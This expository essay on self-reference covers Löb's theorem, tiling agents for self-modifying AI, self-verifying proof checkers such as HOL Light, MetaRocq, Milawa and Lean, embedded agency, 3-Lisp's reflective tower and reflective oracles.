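Deflationists doubt that correspondence with the world explains truth, but they keep ordinary claims about the world. Gordon Worley, who writes about AI alignment, goes further. He argues that comparing beliefs to a map of some territory assumes, before we have any test of truth, that the territory exists. He prefers to start with experience, which we have to rely on anyway, and to call a belief true to the extent that it predicts what we experience. The map then consists of predictions and the territory of experiences, so nobody has to stand outside both to compare them. Worley doesn't rule out an external world, but he wants us to infer it from experience instead of building it into the definition of truth.

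One critic replied with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules. A large enough grid could contain patterns that work as computers, and perhaps as thinkers. Such a thinker might guess correctly that there is a complete list of which cells are on, though it could never read the whole list. Worley answers that the thinker would only be inferring the list from its own experience, however confident it became. This is a fair point about what the thinker can know, but the critic was asking whether its guess is true.

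Another objection is that a false model can make accurate predictions. A second look at a stopped clock can expose its error, but some false models might never make a wrong prediction. Suppose the heating agent believes that a caretaker opens the hall window at noon, when in fact a timer opens a vent. The temperature falls every day just as the agent expects. On Worley's account, the belief appears to be true, although there is no caretaker. A deflationist can easily describe the mistake, because "a caretaker opens the window" is true if and only if a caretaker opens the window, and nobody does.

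Worley could count experiences that the agent would have if someone installed a camera. But what the camera would show depends on what is at the window, whether or not the agent makes a prediction about it.

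## Can a system certify its own reasoning?

The heating agent might know exactly what "hall" refers to and still reason badly about the hall. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem and Löb's theorem limit how far a formal system can certify its own reasoning. These limits matter most for an agent that can rewrite its own program.

### Löb's theorem

Let S be a consistent formal system with enough arithmetic, such as Peano arithmetic. Proofs can be coded as numbers, so S can express "S proves φ" as a sentence about numbers, written □φ. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is that S can't prove "not □(0 = 1)". The usual proof relies on three facts about □.

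1. If S proves φ, then S proves □φ, because it can check the proof by calculation.
2. S proves that if □(φ → ψ) and □φ, then □ψ, because joining two proofs gives a third.
3. S proves that if □φ, then □□φ. This is fact 1, proved within S.

The soundness schema for S consists of the claims □φ → φ ("if S proves φ, then φ"), one for each sentence φ. Löb proved in 1955 that S can prove □φ → φ only if it also proves φ.

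1. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence C that S proves equivalent to □C → φ. In words, C is equivalent to "if S proves C, then φ".
2. S can now reason as follows. Suppose □C. By the equivalence, S then proves □C → φ. By fact 3, S also proves □C. Joining these two proofs gives a proof of φ. So S proves □C → □φ.
3. By assumption, S proves □φ → φ. Together with step 2, this means that S proves □C → φ.
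4. But □C → φ is equivalent to C, so S proves C.
5. By fact 1, S proves □C. With step 3, it follows that S proves φ.

Gödel's second theorem follows if φ is "0 = 1". Since S refutes "0 = 1", the claim □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 is equivalent in S to "not □(0 = 1)". If S proved its own consistency, it would therefore prove 0 = 1.

A heating agent that reasons in S can thus prove "if I prove that the pipes are safe, they are safe" only if it can already prove that the pipes are safe, and then the claim adds nothing. The reasons for trusting S therefore have to include something that S doesn't prove, but this isn't evidence that S is unsound.

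Changing the definition of "proves" can avoid the theorem. Suppose the agent accepts φ only if it has a proof of φ and no proof of "not φ" has a smaller code. S can easily prove that the agent never accepts both a sentence and its negation. But S can no longer prove fact 2 for this notion of acceptance, so the agent can't assume that it will accept the consequences of what it accepts.

The same problem affects theories of knowledge and belief. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) points out that the standard logics of knowledge contain counterparts of the three facts, as well as an axiom that whatever an agent knows is true. If the agent can form sentences like C, Löb's argument turns that axiom into a proof of every sentence. For belief, the weaker axiom that the agent never believes a contradiction is enough to cause inconsistency. The paper proposes two replacement logics and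 notes that most models of agency in game theory, computer science and philosophy use one of the logics that fail.

### An agent that rewrites itself

In 2013, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wrote a report on "tiling" agents, which approve successors much like themselves, so the design repeats like tiles. Yudkowsky's announcement, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, explains why they considered agents that rely on proof. Even small risks of catastrophe add up over many rewrites. If each rewrite has an independent 1% risk, an agent that rewrites itself 100 times has a 63% chance of at least one catastrophe. A proof has no such risk per step if its axioms are true.

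Suppose the heating agent acts only when it has proved in S that the action will keep the pipes from freezing. It considers handing control to a successor that plans faster but follows the same rule. The obvious argument for approving the successor is as follows.

1. The successor will take an action only if S proves that the action is safe.
2. So whatever action it takes, S proves that the action is safe.
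3. So whatever action it takes is safe.

Step 3 needs the soundness schema for S, and by Löb's theorem S can prove only the instances about actions it can already prove safe. The agent could prove that every plan the successor might follow is safe, but then it would not need a faster planner. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore adopted what they called the Vingean principle, that an agent should be able to trust a successor without predicting exactly what it will do.

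An agent trying to build an exact copy of itself would get stuck at the same step, so the difficulty doesn't depend on the successor being cleverer. Weaver discusses this case in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) and notes that the agent can't even affirm the soundness of the reasoning it used before the change.

### A chain of weaker successors

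The agent can approve a successor that uses a weaker theory. Let T₀ be Peano arithmetic, and for each n ≥ 0 let Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ plus the soundness schema for Tₙ.

An agent that reasons in T₃ can approve a successor that acts only on proofs in T₂, because "if T₂ proves that this action is safe, then it is safe" is an axiom of T₃. That successor can approve an agent that uses T₁, which can approve one that uses T₀. The last agent can't approve a successor this way, because T₀ has no soundness schema for any theory in the series.

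An agent that starts with T₁₀₀₀ can make a thousand handovers, but its theory gets weaker each time, even though it rewrites itself in order to improve. Starting beyond all the numbered theories doesn't remove the limit. An agent whose theory includes the soundness schema for all of them combined could let its successor choose T₁₀₀₀ or T₁₀₀₀₀₀₀, but that choice would limit the number of handovers left. Mathematicians use ordinals to number stages beyond the finite ones, and any descending series of ordinals ends after finitely many steps.

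### Attempts to keep the chain going

Herreshoff made the chain endless. In his construction, each theory Tₙ consists of Peano arithmetic and a set of conditional axioms, one for each sentence φ: if no proof of a contradiction in set theory has a code of n or less, then φ holds whenever Tₙ₊₁ proves it. If set theory is consistent, Tₙ can establish the condition by checking every code up to n, so it proves the whole soundness schema for Tₙ₊₁. Each agent can then approve the next.

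These theories are consistent if set theory is, but they all prove that set theory is *inconsistent*. Let θ be the claim that every theory in the chain proves this. Löb's theorem shows that θ is true.

1. Suppose Peano arithmetic proves θ. Then so does every theory in the chain, since each includes Peano arithmetic.
2. Now reason in Tₙ, and suppose that set theory is consistent. Then whatever Tₙ₊₁ proves is so. Tₙ₊₁ proves θ, so θ holds.
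3. By θ, Tₙ₊₁ proves that set theory is inconsistent, so it is inconsistent. This contradicts the supposition, so Tₙ proves that set theory is inconsistent.
4. The same reasoning works for every n, so θ holds. Peano arithmetic can carry out steps 1 to 3, so it proves that if it proves θ, then θ. By Löb's theorem, it proves θ.

Each agent in the chain can trust its successor only because its theory also implies that the chain ends at a number where the contradiction in set theory appears. If set theory is consistent, no such number exists.

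Endless trust can also lead an agent to neglect its goal. Suppose the goal is for somebody to service the boiler eventually. Each day, the agent can either service it or leave it to a successor that acts only if it has proved that the goal will be achieved. An agent that fully trusts such successors can infer that leaving the boiler to the next one will achieve the goal. If each successor reasons the same way, nobody ever services the boiler. Researchers call this the procrastination paradox, and Herreshoff's chain is vulnerable to it. Löb's theorem therefore sometimes blocks mistaken inferences, as well as getting in the way of sensible agents.

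Another method in the 2013 report uses the same theory for every agent. The theory contains an unspecified number, κ, which works like an allowance of trust. Roughly, if the theory proves something about κ, the agent may conclude that it holds for κ − 1, as long as κ is above 0. The axioms are true whatever number κ is, but the agent's conclusions about its successors depend on κ being large enough, and the theory can't prove how large it is. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wrote that their methods avoid the obstacle but only partly address the underlying puzzles.

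A simpler option is to keep a fixed checker and let the agent rewrite only the part of its program that suggests plans. The checker tests each plan as it is proposed, so nobody has to trust the new planner in advance. Weaver similarly suggests restricting which parts of its code a machine may rewrite. However, the agent can never improve the checker, and the method relies on proofs staying valid when the agent learns something new. Yudkowsky notes that probabilistic judgements lack this stability, because new evidence can turn a good plan into a bad one.

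### Trust without proof

Most real agents would have to act on probabilities, and Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) build on this by studying agents that choose the action with the highest expected utility. They count an agent as trusting its later self if it wouldn't prefer to modify that later self.

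Demski and colleagues' main result concerns an agent that treats each observation separately and chooses the response that would have looked best in advance, according to its initial beliefs. Under five assumptions, they prove that such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. The result respects the Vingean principle because the agent needs to know only that it will follow the same procedure later, not what it will do.

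One assumption rules out cases where the agent's own choices aren't coordinated, because a theorem that agents don't want to modify themselves has to exclude them. In the paper's example, an agent chooses a red or a green button, then loses its memory of the choice and chooses again. It gets 10 dollars for choosing green twice, 5 dollars for red twice, and nothing otherwise. If the agent expects its other choice to be red, it will choose red, although it would do better to rewrite itself to choose green both times.

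Another assumption is that the environment rewards what the agent does, not how it came to do it. A third is that each self-modification can change the agent's response to only one observation. Demski and colleagues call these limits on self-modification severe but expect that later work can relax them.

The most doubtful assumption is that the agent rates its later choice at least as highly as it would if it already knew which choice was best. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. The theorem therefore applies only if the agent already has a good deal of confidence in its decisions, and that confidence is close to what the theorem was supposed to explain.

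The argument also requires the agent to have expectations about its own expectations. The 2013 probability function could supply these, but no program can compute it. A logical inductor is computable and trusts its later beliefs in the long run, but Demski and colleagues report that it doesn't yet support a suitable version of their decision procedure. They conjecture that a modified inductor would, and describe their results so far as mathematical sketches.

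### Can the system supply its own higher level?

An agent that uses T₀ could also move up the chain to T₁ by adding the soundness schema for T₀. A simple program can write out the new axioms, and they don't need a richer language, because "if T₀ proves φ, then φ" is already a sentence of arithmetic whenever φ is. Some philosophers argue that anyone who accepts a theory is already committed to its soundness, in which case the step only makes that commitment explicit. But T₀ can't prove that the step is safe, and a program that took such steps automatically would take them whether or not its theory was sound.

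In his 1939 work, Alan Turing studied a sequence of systems in which each stage adds the soundness schema for the stage before. Stage ω comes after all the finite stages and combines them. Stage ω + 1 then adds the soundness schema for stage ω, and the process continues. To state that schema, you need a definition of stage ω's axioms, which means choosing a program that lists them. Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger (2024), in *Feferman's completeness theorem*, emphasise that what the later stages prove depends on this choice as well as on the number of stages.

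Turing showed that much depends on the choice of program. For any true sentence of the form "every number has F", where a calculation can check whether a given number has F, there is a choice of program for which stage ω + 1 proves the sentence.

1. Write a program P that starts by listing the axioms of Peano arithmetic. P then checks the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on in turn. As long as each number has F, it lists the axioms of the corresponding stage.
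2. If P ever finds a number without F, it adds the soundness schema for the theory that P itself lists. The diagonal lemma makes it possible to write such a program.
3. Every number does have F, so this never happens, and P lists exactly the axioms of stage ω.
4. Stage ω + 1 adds the soundness schema for the theory that P lists. It can now reason that if some number lacked F, that theory would include its own soundness schema. The theory would then prove its own consistency and so, by Gödel's second theorem, be inconsistent.
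5. But by the soundness schema, the theory doesn't prove 0 = 1. So every number has F.

The proof does not involve any investigation of F. To know that P lists the axioms of stage ω, rather than a theory that includes its own soundness schema, you must already know that every number has F. If you ran the same construction on a false sentence, P would list an inconsistent theory, and adding that theory's soundness schema would make the resulting system inconsistent too.

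Turing conjectured that some path of this kind reaches every true sentence of arithmetic. Solomon Feferman showed in 1962 that this is false for the schema Turing used, but true for a stronger one. For every arithmetical formula F, the stronger schema includes the claim "for every number n, if the theory proves F(n), then F(n)".

Pakhomov and colleagues prove Feferman's theorem in new ways and find how long the paths must be. If you allow any computable ordering of the stages, a path of length ω + 1 is enough for any true sentence with three alternating blocks of quantifiers, starting with "every", ω² + 1 is enough for five blocks, and so on. They regard these limits as a negative result, because a short path can reach a very hard theorem if the ordering encodes the answer. With natural orderings, by contrast, the number of stages needed reflects how strong a theory is.

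Feferman also showed that the theories along a single path through the ordinals can prove every truth of arithmetic. But according to *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021), identifying such a path is harder than identifying the truths of arithmetic. So a system can write out its own higher levels, and some choice of levels will settle any question in arithmetic, but the system has no independent way to find that choice.

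### Proof checkers that check themselves

Mathematicians and programmers use software called proof assistants to check proofs line by line. Each has a small core, the kernel, that decides whether a proof is valid. A bug in the kernel could let through a proof of a false statement, so several groups have used proof assistants to verify the assistants' own kernels.

In 2006, John Harrison used the proof assistant HOL Light to verify a model of its own kernel, which is about 400 lines long. Because of Gödel's theorem, he wrote two separate consistency proofs. In the first, he used the full system to prove that HOL Light is consistent without its axiom of infinity. In the second, he proved that the full system is consistent by adding an axiom that asserts the existence of a much larger collection of sets. In both proofs, the theory he used was stronger than the one he certified. His model left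 out the kernel's mechanism for introducing definitions.

The MetaRocq project used the proof assistant Coq, now called Rocq, to verify a checker for Coq itself. It proved that the checker accepts exactly the terms that Coq's rules allow. The proof assumes normalization, which means roughly that simplifying a valid term always ends. Normalization implies that Coq is consistent, so if Coq is consistent, it can't prove normalization. The project also takes for granted the part of the kernel that checks whether recursive definitions are acceptable. Carneiro's 2026 paper *Lean4Lean* reports that MetaRocq's checker can't yet handle Coq's standard library because it lacks some of the kernel's features.

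Jared Davis built the theorem prover Milawa, described in his 2009 doctoral thesis, by starting with a proof checker simple enough for people to inspect. He used it to verify a more powerful checker, which then verified another, and so on. At each step he proved that if the new checker accepts a formula, the original checker could also have proved it. This doesn't conflict with Löb's theorem, since it shows only that the formula has a proof, not that it is true. Davis and Magnus Myreen later proved Milawa sound down to its machine code, but they did so in another proof assistant, HOL4.

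An agent could tile in the same way, by approving a successor once it has proved that the successor acts only on what S can prove, without asking whether S is sound. The agent's standards would then stay the same across generations, but if S contains a false axiom about the boiler, every successor would inherit it.

The most recent of these projects concerns Lean, which many mathematicians now use. Carneiro wrote a second checker for Lean, in Lean, and is verifying it there. On the main mathematical library and the code it depends on, the new checker took about 59 minutes, compared with 45 for the original kernel. Carneiro has verified the main body of the checker, but only for a fixed set of definitions, and the verification doesn't cover inductive types, which Lean uses to define types such as the natural numbers. It also relies on conjectures that he published as theorems in 2019, before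 an error turned up in the proof.

| Checker | Proved | Assumed or left out |
|---|---|---|
| HOL Light | Consistency of the system without infinity, and of the full system | Full HOL Light for the first proof and a larger universe of sets for the second. Definitions left out |
| Coq | The checker accepts exactly what the rules allow | Normalization, and the test for recursive definitions |
| Milawa | Each checker accepts only what the first one could prove | The soundness of the first checker |
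| Lean | Most of the checker follows the rules, for fixed definitions | Conjectures about the rules. Inductive types and new definitions left out |

None of the projects on Lean, Coq or HOL Light gives an unconditional proof of soundness from within. In 2019, Carneiro showed that an earlier version of Lean is consistent if set theory with certain very large sets is consistent. In a January 2026 talk, he still listed a formal version of Lean's soundness proof as missing. Carneiro also notes that simplification in Lean doesn't always end, so unlike MetaRocq, he couldn't assume normalization. His checker instead gives up after 1,000 nested calls.

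Even so, Carneiro found a serious bug while working on Lean. To save time, Lean's kernel stores a 20-bit number with each expression that shows whether it contains certain variables. Carneiro couldn't prove that this number was always right, and discovered that it overflowed and reset to zero when an expression was nested deeply enough. The kernel then treated an expression with a variable as if it had none, which made it possible to prove a false statement. Lean's developers fixed the bug. Comparing the two checkers' verdicts might never have exposed it, because both checkers use the same code to store expressions. The verification still relies on an assumption about the stored number that is false under Lean's definition, although the fix prevents the cases in which the assumption would fail.

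Kernels go wrong through ordinary programming errors, and trying to prove a kernel correct is a good way to find them. This is probably the main practical value of self-verification, since it can't remove doubts about the axioms.

### Theories that prove their own consistency

Gödel's theorem applies only to systems with enough arithmetic, and the logician Dan Willard has built weaker theories that prove their own consistency. These theories can express addition and multiplication, but they lack the axiom that any two numbers have a product. The proof of Gödel's theorem requires a system to reason about codes of proofs, and then about the much larger codes of proofs about those proofs. Repeated multiplication produces large numbers very quickly. A theory that can't prove that products always exist may be unable to prove that the codes it needs exist, in which case the proof of Gödel's theorem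 doesn't work for that theory.

Willard uses the diagonal lemma to add an axiom that refers to itself: "No proof from these axioms, including this one, leads to a contradiction." Anyone can add such an axiom to any theory, but by Gödel's theorem it would make Peano arithmetic inconsistent. Willard proved, working outside his weak theories, that they remain consistent after the addition.

Willard's theories can still include every theorem of Peano arithmetic of the form "every number has F", where F has only bounded quantifiers. But which operations they can assume always have a result depends on what counts as a proof. If proofs can't use intermediate lemmas, the theory can have the axiom that any two numbers have a sum, but Gödel's theorem applies again if it also has the same axiom for products. For ordinary proofs, Robert Solovay, extending work by Pavel Pudlák, showed that Gödel's theorem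 applies even if the theory only has the axiom that every number has a successor, along with basic facts about addition and multiplication.

So Löb's theorem doesn't apply to every possible reasoner. But an agent with one of Willard's theories certifies its own consistency by adopting that consistency as an axiom, and our reason to believe the axiom is a proof in a stronger theory. The agent also needs more than consistency, since a consistent theory can prove falsehoods, as the theories in Herreshoff's chain do. And it would have to do without some elementary mathematics that it might want for its plans.

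### What this means for the six views

Certifying the reasoning of a system S requires stronger axioms than those of S, but they can be in the same language, even on the view that truth needs a richer one. A truth predicate is required only to say in a single statement that everything S proves is true. Truth-value gaps don't give a system a way to certify itself, since one can't assume within the Kripke-Feferman system that all its theorems are true.

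Deflationists who accept compositional axioms and full induction for "true" have good grounds for trusting Peano arithmetic, but Gödel's theorem also applies to the enlarged theory.

Löb's theorem leaves the views about what symbols mean mostly unaffected. If a person's mathematical reasoning could be captured in a consistent formal system of ordinary strength, the theorem would apply to that reasoning too. Someone who thinks that symbols need an outside interpreter therefore can't assume that a human interpreter who checks the system's reasoning would escape the theorem. A defender of teleosemantics can add that selection tends to preserve habits of inference that worked, which is evidence that the habits are reliable in familiar conditions, though not that they will remain so after an agent has rewritten itself.

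Certification matters most for the view that approximate self-knowledge is enough. If probabilities let an agent trust successors it can't predict, exact self-certification may be unnecessary. The 2025 results don't establish this, because they assume so much about the agent's confidence in its own choices. A convincing result would show that an agent able to run on a real computer can approve such successors without assuming that its own decisions are good and without putting off its goals forever. The opposite result would be a version of Löb's theorem for probabilities, showing that any agent confident enough to approve such successors must sometimes be confident of something false or neglect its goals.

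## Can an agent's world model contain the agent?

The heating agent runs on a computer in the cellar. The computer gives off heat, and the agent's decisions this evening affect how warm the hall is tomorrow, so a complete model of the building has to include the computer. The model is stored on that computer, so the model would have to include itself.

### Storing yourself and running yourself

Suppose the computer has a million bits of memory, which gives the memory 2^1,000,000 possible states. The whole building has more possible states, since the hall can be warm or cold for each state of the memory. So the agent can't have a separate memory state for every possible state of the building.

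In the standard theory of learning, a Bayesian reasoner starts with a large collection of complete hypotheses about the world and drops those that its observations rule out. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) explain in *Embedded Agency* that an agent smaller than its world can't store even one accurate hypothesis in full detail. The exception is a world so regular that a short program could generate a description of everything in it, including the agent, and a building full of people and draughts isn't that regular.

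Even with unlimited memory, an agent can't find out what it will do by running an exact copy of its own program and waiting for the result. If the program finished after k steps, the copy would too. But the original has to run the copy for k steps and then use the result, which takes more than k steps. This is a contradiction, so the program never finishes.

A rough self-model, such as "I usually switch the boiler on at six", avoids both problems by leaving most of the details out.

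### A program that has its own text

A program can still obtain its complete source code, by the logician Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem. For any program Q with two inputs, there is a program P that does, on any input y, exactly what Q does when given P's source code and y. A programmer can therefore write Q as though its first input were the source code of the program being run, and this assumption is correct when P runs.

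1. Let D be a procedure that takes the text x of a two-input program and writes a new one-input program: "On input y, run x on x and y."
2. Let R be the two-input program "On inputs x and y, run Q on D(x) and y." Call its text r.
3. Let P be the program D(r). By step 1, P responds to an input y by running R on r and y.
4. By step 2, this means running Q on D(r) and y. But D(r) is P's own text.

This is the proof of the diagonal lemma with programs in place of sentences. P contains r only once, and uses it both as instructions and as material for rebuilding P's whole text, so P doesn't have to contain a smaller copy of itself.

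A program's text can be much shorter than the memory it uses, so the heating agent could write out its own program and have plenty of room left. It can also look up the contents of its memory when it needs them, without keeping a second copy. But it often can't work out what the program will do before the program does it.

Having its own source code can even make an agent's decisions worse. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that can take either 5 dollars or 10. It has its own source code and its world's, and the world pays out whatever amount the agent takes. The agent looks for proofs of sentences of the form "if I take the 5, I get x, and if I take the 10, I get y". If it finds a proof of such a sentence with x greater than y, it takes the 5, and otherwise it takes the 10. Let F be the sentence "If I take the 5, I get 5 dollars, and if I take the 10, I get nothing."

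1. Suppose F is provable. If the agent searches long enough, it finds a proof and takes the 5.
2. It then gets 5 dollars, so the first half of F is true. The second half is also true, because in classical logic an "if" sentence is true when its "if" part is false.
3. So if F is provable, F is true. The agent's proof system can establish this too, and by Löb's theorem it therefore proves F.
4. The agent finds a proof and takes the 5.

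The proof is valid and F is true, but F is a poor basis for predicting what would happen if the agent took the 10. Using probabilities leads to a similar problem. If an agent is certain that it won't take the 10, then its conditional probability for any result of taking the 10 is 0 divided by 0. So an agent that models itself needs a way to evaluate actions that it knows it won't take, and Demski and Garrabrant list finding one among the major open problems.

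### An agent outside its world

AIXI, an ideal agent defined by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, avoids these problems because its world doesn't contain it. It sends actions to an environment and receives observations and rewards. Its hypotheses are all the programs that could be producing those observations and rewards. A program n bits long gets a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so shorter programs count for more. AIXI discards any program that conflicts with what has happened so far, then chooses the action with the highest expected total reward.

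Demski and Garrabrant compare an agent that is separate from its environment, such as AIXI, to someone playing a video game, who interacts with the game only through the screen and controller and never has to think about his own brain. AIXI's hypotheses are all computable, but AIXI itself isn't, so none of them describes a world that contains AIXI.

This matters once there are two such agents. A Bayesian's predictions become accurate in the long run if its initial beliefs contain a "grain of truth", meaning that they give positive probability to what is really going on. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) explains that AIXI has no such guarantee in a world that contains another AIXI.

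Adding the missing hypothesis doesn't solve the problem. Suppose Ann adds Bob's strategy to the strategies she considers possible. This changes her beliefs and may change her best strategy. If it does, Bob must add her new strategy to his list, which may change his best strategy, and so on. They need a collection of strategies that already includes the best ones for people who consider the strategies in that collection possible.

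An agent can also predict its own actions without its world model containing the agent. Meulemans and colleagues discuss a version of AIXI that predicts its actions and observations together, using the same kind of computable hypotheses. Its own behaviour still lies outside those hypotheses, and it fails to learn some sequences of actions and observations.

### An endless tower on a finite machine

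A program that runs itself within itself never finishes if every level has to do new work. Brian Cantwell Smith's programming language 3-Lisp shows that a program with infinitely many levels can still finish if almost all of them do nothing new.

Computers often run a program with an interpreter, another program that reads the first and carries out its instructions. A BASIC program might have an interpreter written in machine language, which runs on microcode, where the series ends. In 3-Lisp, the interpreter is itself a 3-Lisp program. Des Rivières (1983) explains in *The Implementation of Procedurally Reflective Languages* that a second copy of the interpreter runs the first, a third runs the second, and so on without end.

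Each interpreter records the state of the level below it: the expression it is working on, the current values of the variables, and what remains to be done with the result. A 3-Lisp program can include "reflective procedures", which run one level up and can use and change these records.

As a reflective procedure, for example, "if" receives its two instructions unprocessed and has the interpreter carry out only one. An ordinary procedure receives its inputs only after the interpreter has carried them out. If "if" were ordinary, the interpreter would carry out both instructions in "if the hall is cold, switch the boiler on, otherwise switch it off" before "if" could choose between them.

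A finite machine can run this language because most levels, which des Rivières calls "boring", only run the interpreter's standard code. An ordinary program has one interpreter that does something specific to that program, and all the levels above it are boring, so a conventional interpreter, which he calls G, can replace the whole tower. A program with its own reflective procedures needs more levels, and des Rivières describes how to add them.

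1. Run the program directly on G.
2. If G detects that the program needs another level, start again with a copy of the 3-Lisp interpreter between the program and G.
3. Repeat this until there are enough levels.

If level n is the highest one that isn't boring, the program needs n − 1 copies of the 3-Lisp interpreter, with G running the last. Faster implementations add a level when the program needs it, without starting again. A program that keeps moving to higher levels never finishes, just like a program in any other language that keeps calling itself.

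Within the language, another copy of the interpreter always runs the interpreter. In practice, G runs the last copy, and hardware ultimately runs G. In another draft of the paper, des Rivières and Smith remark that at the hardware level there is no further program, "and therefore no question of who runs it." This resembles Wittgenstein's point about rules.

The tower accurately describes how 3-Lisp programs run, but the description is incomplete. According to the *3-LISP Reference Manual* (1982), the interpreter's code doesn't show how an infinite tower can be implemented finitely, so the manual includes a separate program that does this. Wand and Friedman's *The Mystery of the Tower Revealed* describes the tower without using reflection.

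The interpreter also defines addition in terms of addition. It evaluates 2 + 2 using the addition of the level above, just as Tarski's clause for ∧ uses the word "and". A self-model of this kind lets a program examine and change how it runs, but someone who didn't understand addition couldn't learn it from the interpreter.

### Oracles that cover their own users

3-Lisp gives a program access to the records as it runs, but doesn't predict what the program will do. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) consider prediction in *Reflective Oracles*, starting with a game called Matching Pennies. Two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins a dollar if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ.

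Suppose both players are deterministic programs that have each other's source code, which Kleene's theorem allows, and that each can predict the other. If the first chooses heads, the second chooses tails. But the first would have predicted this and chosen tails. Every other pair of choices is unstable in the same way.

To study problems that no program can solve, computer scientists imagine an oracle, a device that answers certain questions in one step. A halting oracle determines whether any ordinary program eventually stops, but it can't, in general, do this for programs that use the halting oracle. A stronger oracle could, but not for programs that use the stronger oracle. The result is a hierarchy of oracles, similar to Tarski's hierarchy of languages.

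A reflective oracle instead answers questions about programs that use that same oracle. Let a machine be a program that can flip coins and consult the oracle. A query consists of a fraction p and a machine M that stops with probability 1 and outputs 0 or 1. The question is whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than p. The oracle is reflective if its answers to all such queries meet three conditions.

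- If the probability that M outputs 1 is greater than p, the answer is always yes.
- If that probability is less than p, the answer is always no.
- If it is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, with any fixed probability of yes.

Now take a machine that queries the oracle on whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability q, the machine outputs 1 with probability 1 − q.

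1. Suppose 1 − q is greater than one half. Then the answer must always be yes, so q is 1, and the machine never outputs 1. This is a contradiction.
2. Suppose 1 − q is less than one half. Then the answer must always be no, so q is 0, and the machine always outputs 1. This is also a contradiction.
3. So 1 − q is exactly one half. The oracle may then answer at random, and q must be one half too.

The only consistent answer is therefore a fair coin flip. If the machine used a threshold of 30% instead, the oracle would have to answer yes 70% of the time, and the machine would output 1 30% of the time. The probability of the sentence G from 2013 also ended up exactly at its threshold, but that reflected uncertainty about an infinitely small difference, whereas the oracle's answers actually vary at random from one query to the next.

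A machine that instead does what the oracle predicts outputs 1 after a yes and 0 after a no. If the oracle says yes with probability q, the machine therefore outputs 1 with probability q, and q can consistently be 0, one half or 1. As with Kripke's truth-teller, nothing about the machine determines which value is right, so different reflective oracles can give different answers.

### What the oracle makes possible

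A machine can use the oracle to estimate any machine's output probability, including its own, to within any margin of error. It tests whether the probability is greater than one half, then tests a quarter or three quarters depending on the answer, and keeps halving the range this way. If it tests the exact value, the oracle's answer may be random, but the search still converges on that value. No finite number of queries is guaranteed to reveal the value exactly, which prevents the paradox.

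An agent can also use the oracle to choose between actions. Suppose action 0 pays $20, which is worth 1 to the agent, and action 1 pays $15, which is worth 0.75. The agent describes a machine that outputs 1 with probability (0.75 − 1 + 1)/2, or 37.5%. In general, this probability is above one half exactly when action 1 is better. The agent asks the oracle whether the probability is above one half, gets the answer no and takes action 0.

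The agent can compare its actions in a world containing other agents that choose the same way. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that such agents always play a Nash equilibrium, in which each agent's strategy is a best response to the others'. In Matching Pennies, each player chooses heads half the time, and the randomness comes from the oracle.

This doesn't solve the 5-and-10 problem, because Fallenstein and colleagues assume that the agent starts with a function that gives the result of each action, including the ones it won't take.

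### Is the oracle an external evaluator?

No computer program can be a reflective oracle, even one that flips coins. Suppose a program were one. We could then write a machine that has its own source code and the program's, and that estimates the probability that the program answers yes when asked whether the machine is more likely than not to output 1. The machine outputs 0 if its estimate establishes that this probability is above one third, and outputs 1 otherwise. If the estimate is close enough, the machine outputs 1 only when the probability is below two thirds. In both cases the program answers wrongly about the machine more than a third of the time, which a reflective oracle cannot do.

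This machine always gives the same output. If the output is 0, the oracle should never answer yes, but the machine found that the oracle answers yes more than a third of the time. If the output is 1, the oracle should always answer yes, but the machine found that it answers yes less than two thirds of the time. The machine never queries the oracle, so random answers from the oracle can't avoid the contradiction.

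A program can still approximate a suitably chosen reflective oracle in the limit. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* extends a 2016 result by Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein. The program keeps revising its estimate of how often the oracle answers yes to a given query, and the estimates converge to the right value. But the program can't determine how close its estimates are. At each stage, the approximation is an ordinary program, so by the argument above it gets some machine wrong. Later stages correct that error, but each gets another machine wrong.

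Some sets of queries are easier to answer. For any finite set of machines that query the oracle only about one another, with a limit on the number of queries, Fallenstein and colleagues construct a game whose Nash equilibria give suitable answers. Known algorithms can find such an equilibrium.

The oracle is external in one sense, since a machine without it can't compute its answers, and the proof that it exists uses a fixed-point theorem from outside the system. But it isn't a richer language, because it answers questions about the machines that use it, so no further oracle is necessary. It also doesn't interpret symbols or certify reasoning.

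The oracle also determines choices that the machines leave open. Suppose two drivers each choose left or right and want to match. They could both choose left, both choose right, or both choose at random, and a reflective oracle exists for each equilibrium. If the drivers share an oracle, they coordinate without having agreed on a side. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* acknowledges that it is hard to justify assuming that all players use the same oracle. It speculates that the assumption might be reasonable for members of a common culture or for parts of a single mind.

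### An agent that predicts its own policy

An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what has happened so far. In 2023, Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed Self-AIXI, an agent that keeps one set of hypotheses about its environment and another about which policy it is following. It chooses the action that would be best if it then behaved as it predicts it will. Game-playing programs do something similar when they use a learned model of their own choices to narrow the search for a good move.

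Self-AIXI doesn't plan its whole future, but Catt and colleagues showed that it comes to behave like AIXI under certain conditions. One condition is that the policies it considers include the one it actually follows. Catt and colleagues didn't construct a set of policies that meets this condition.

In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth*, the agent Self-AIXI considers all the policies that a machine with a given reflective oracle can follow. One theorem applies to any set of environments with a mixture that gives each environment a positive weight and whose predictions a program can estimate to any chosen precision. For such a set, Self-AIXI has a policy, possibly involving random choices, that is among those it considers. No program can list all the environments whose predictions can be estimated this way, so the theorem can't simply apply to all of them at once. A second theorem avoids this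 limit by letting the environments use the oracle too.

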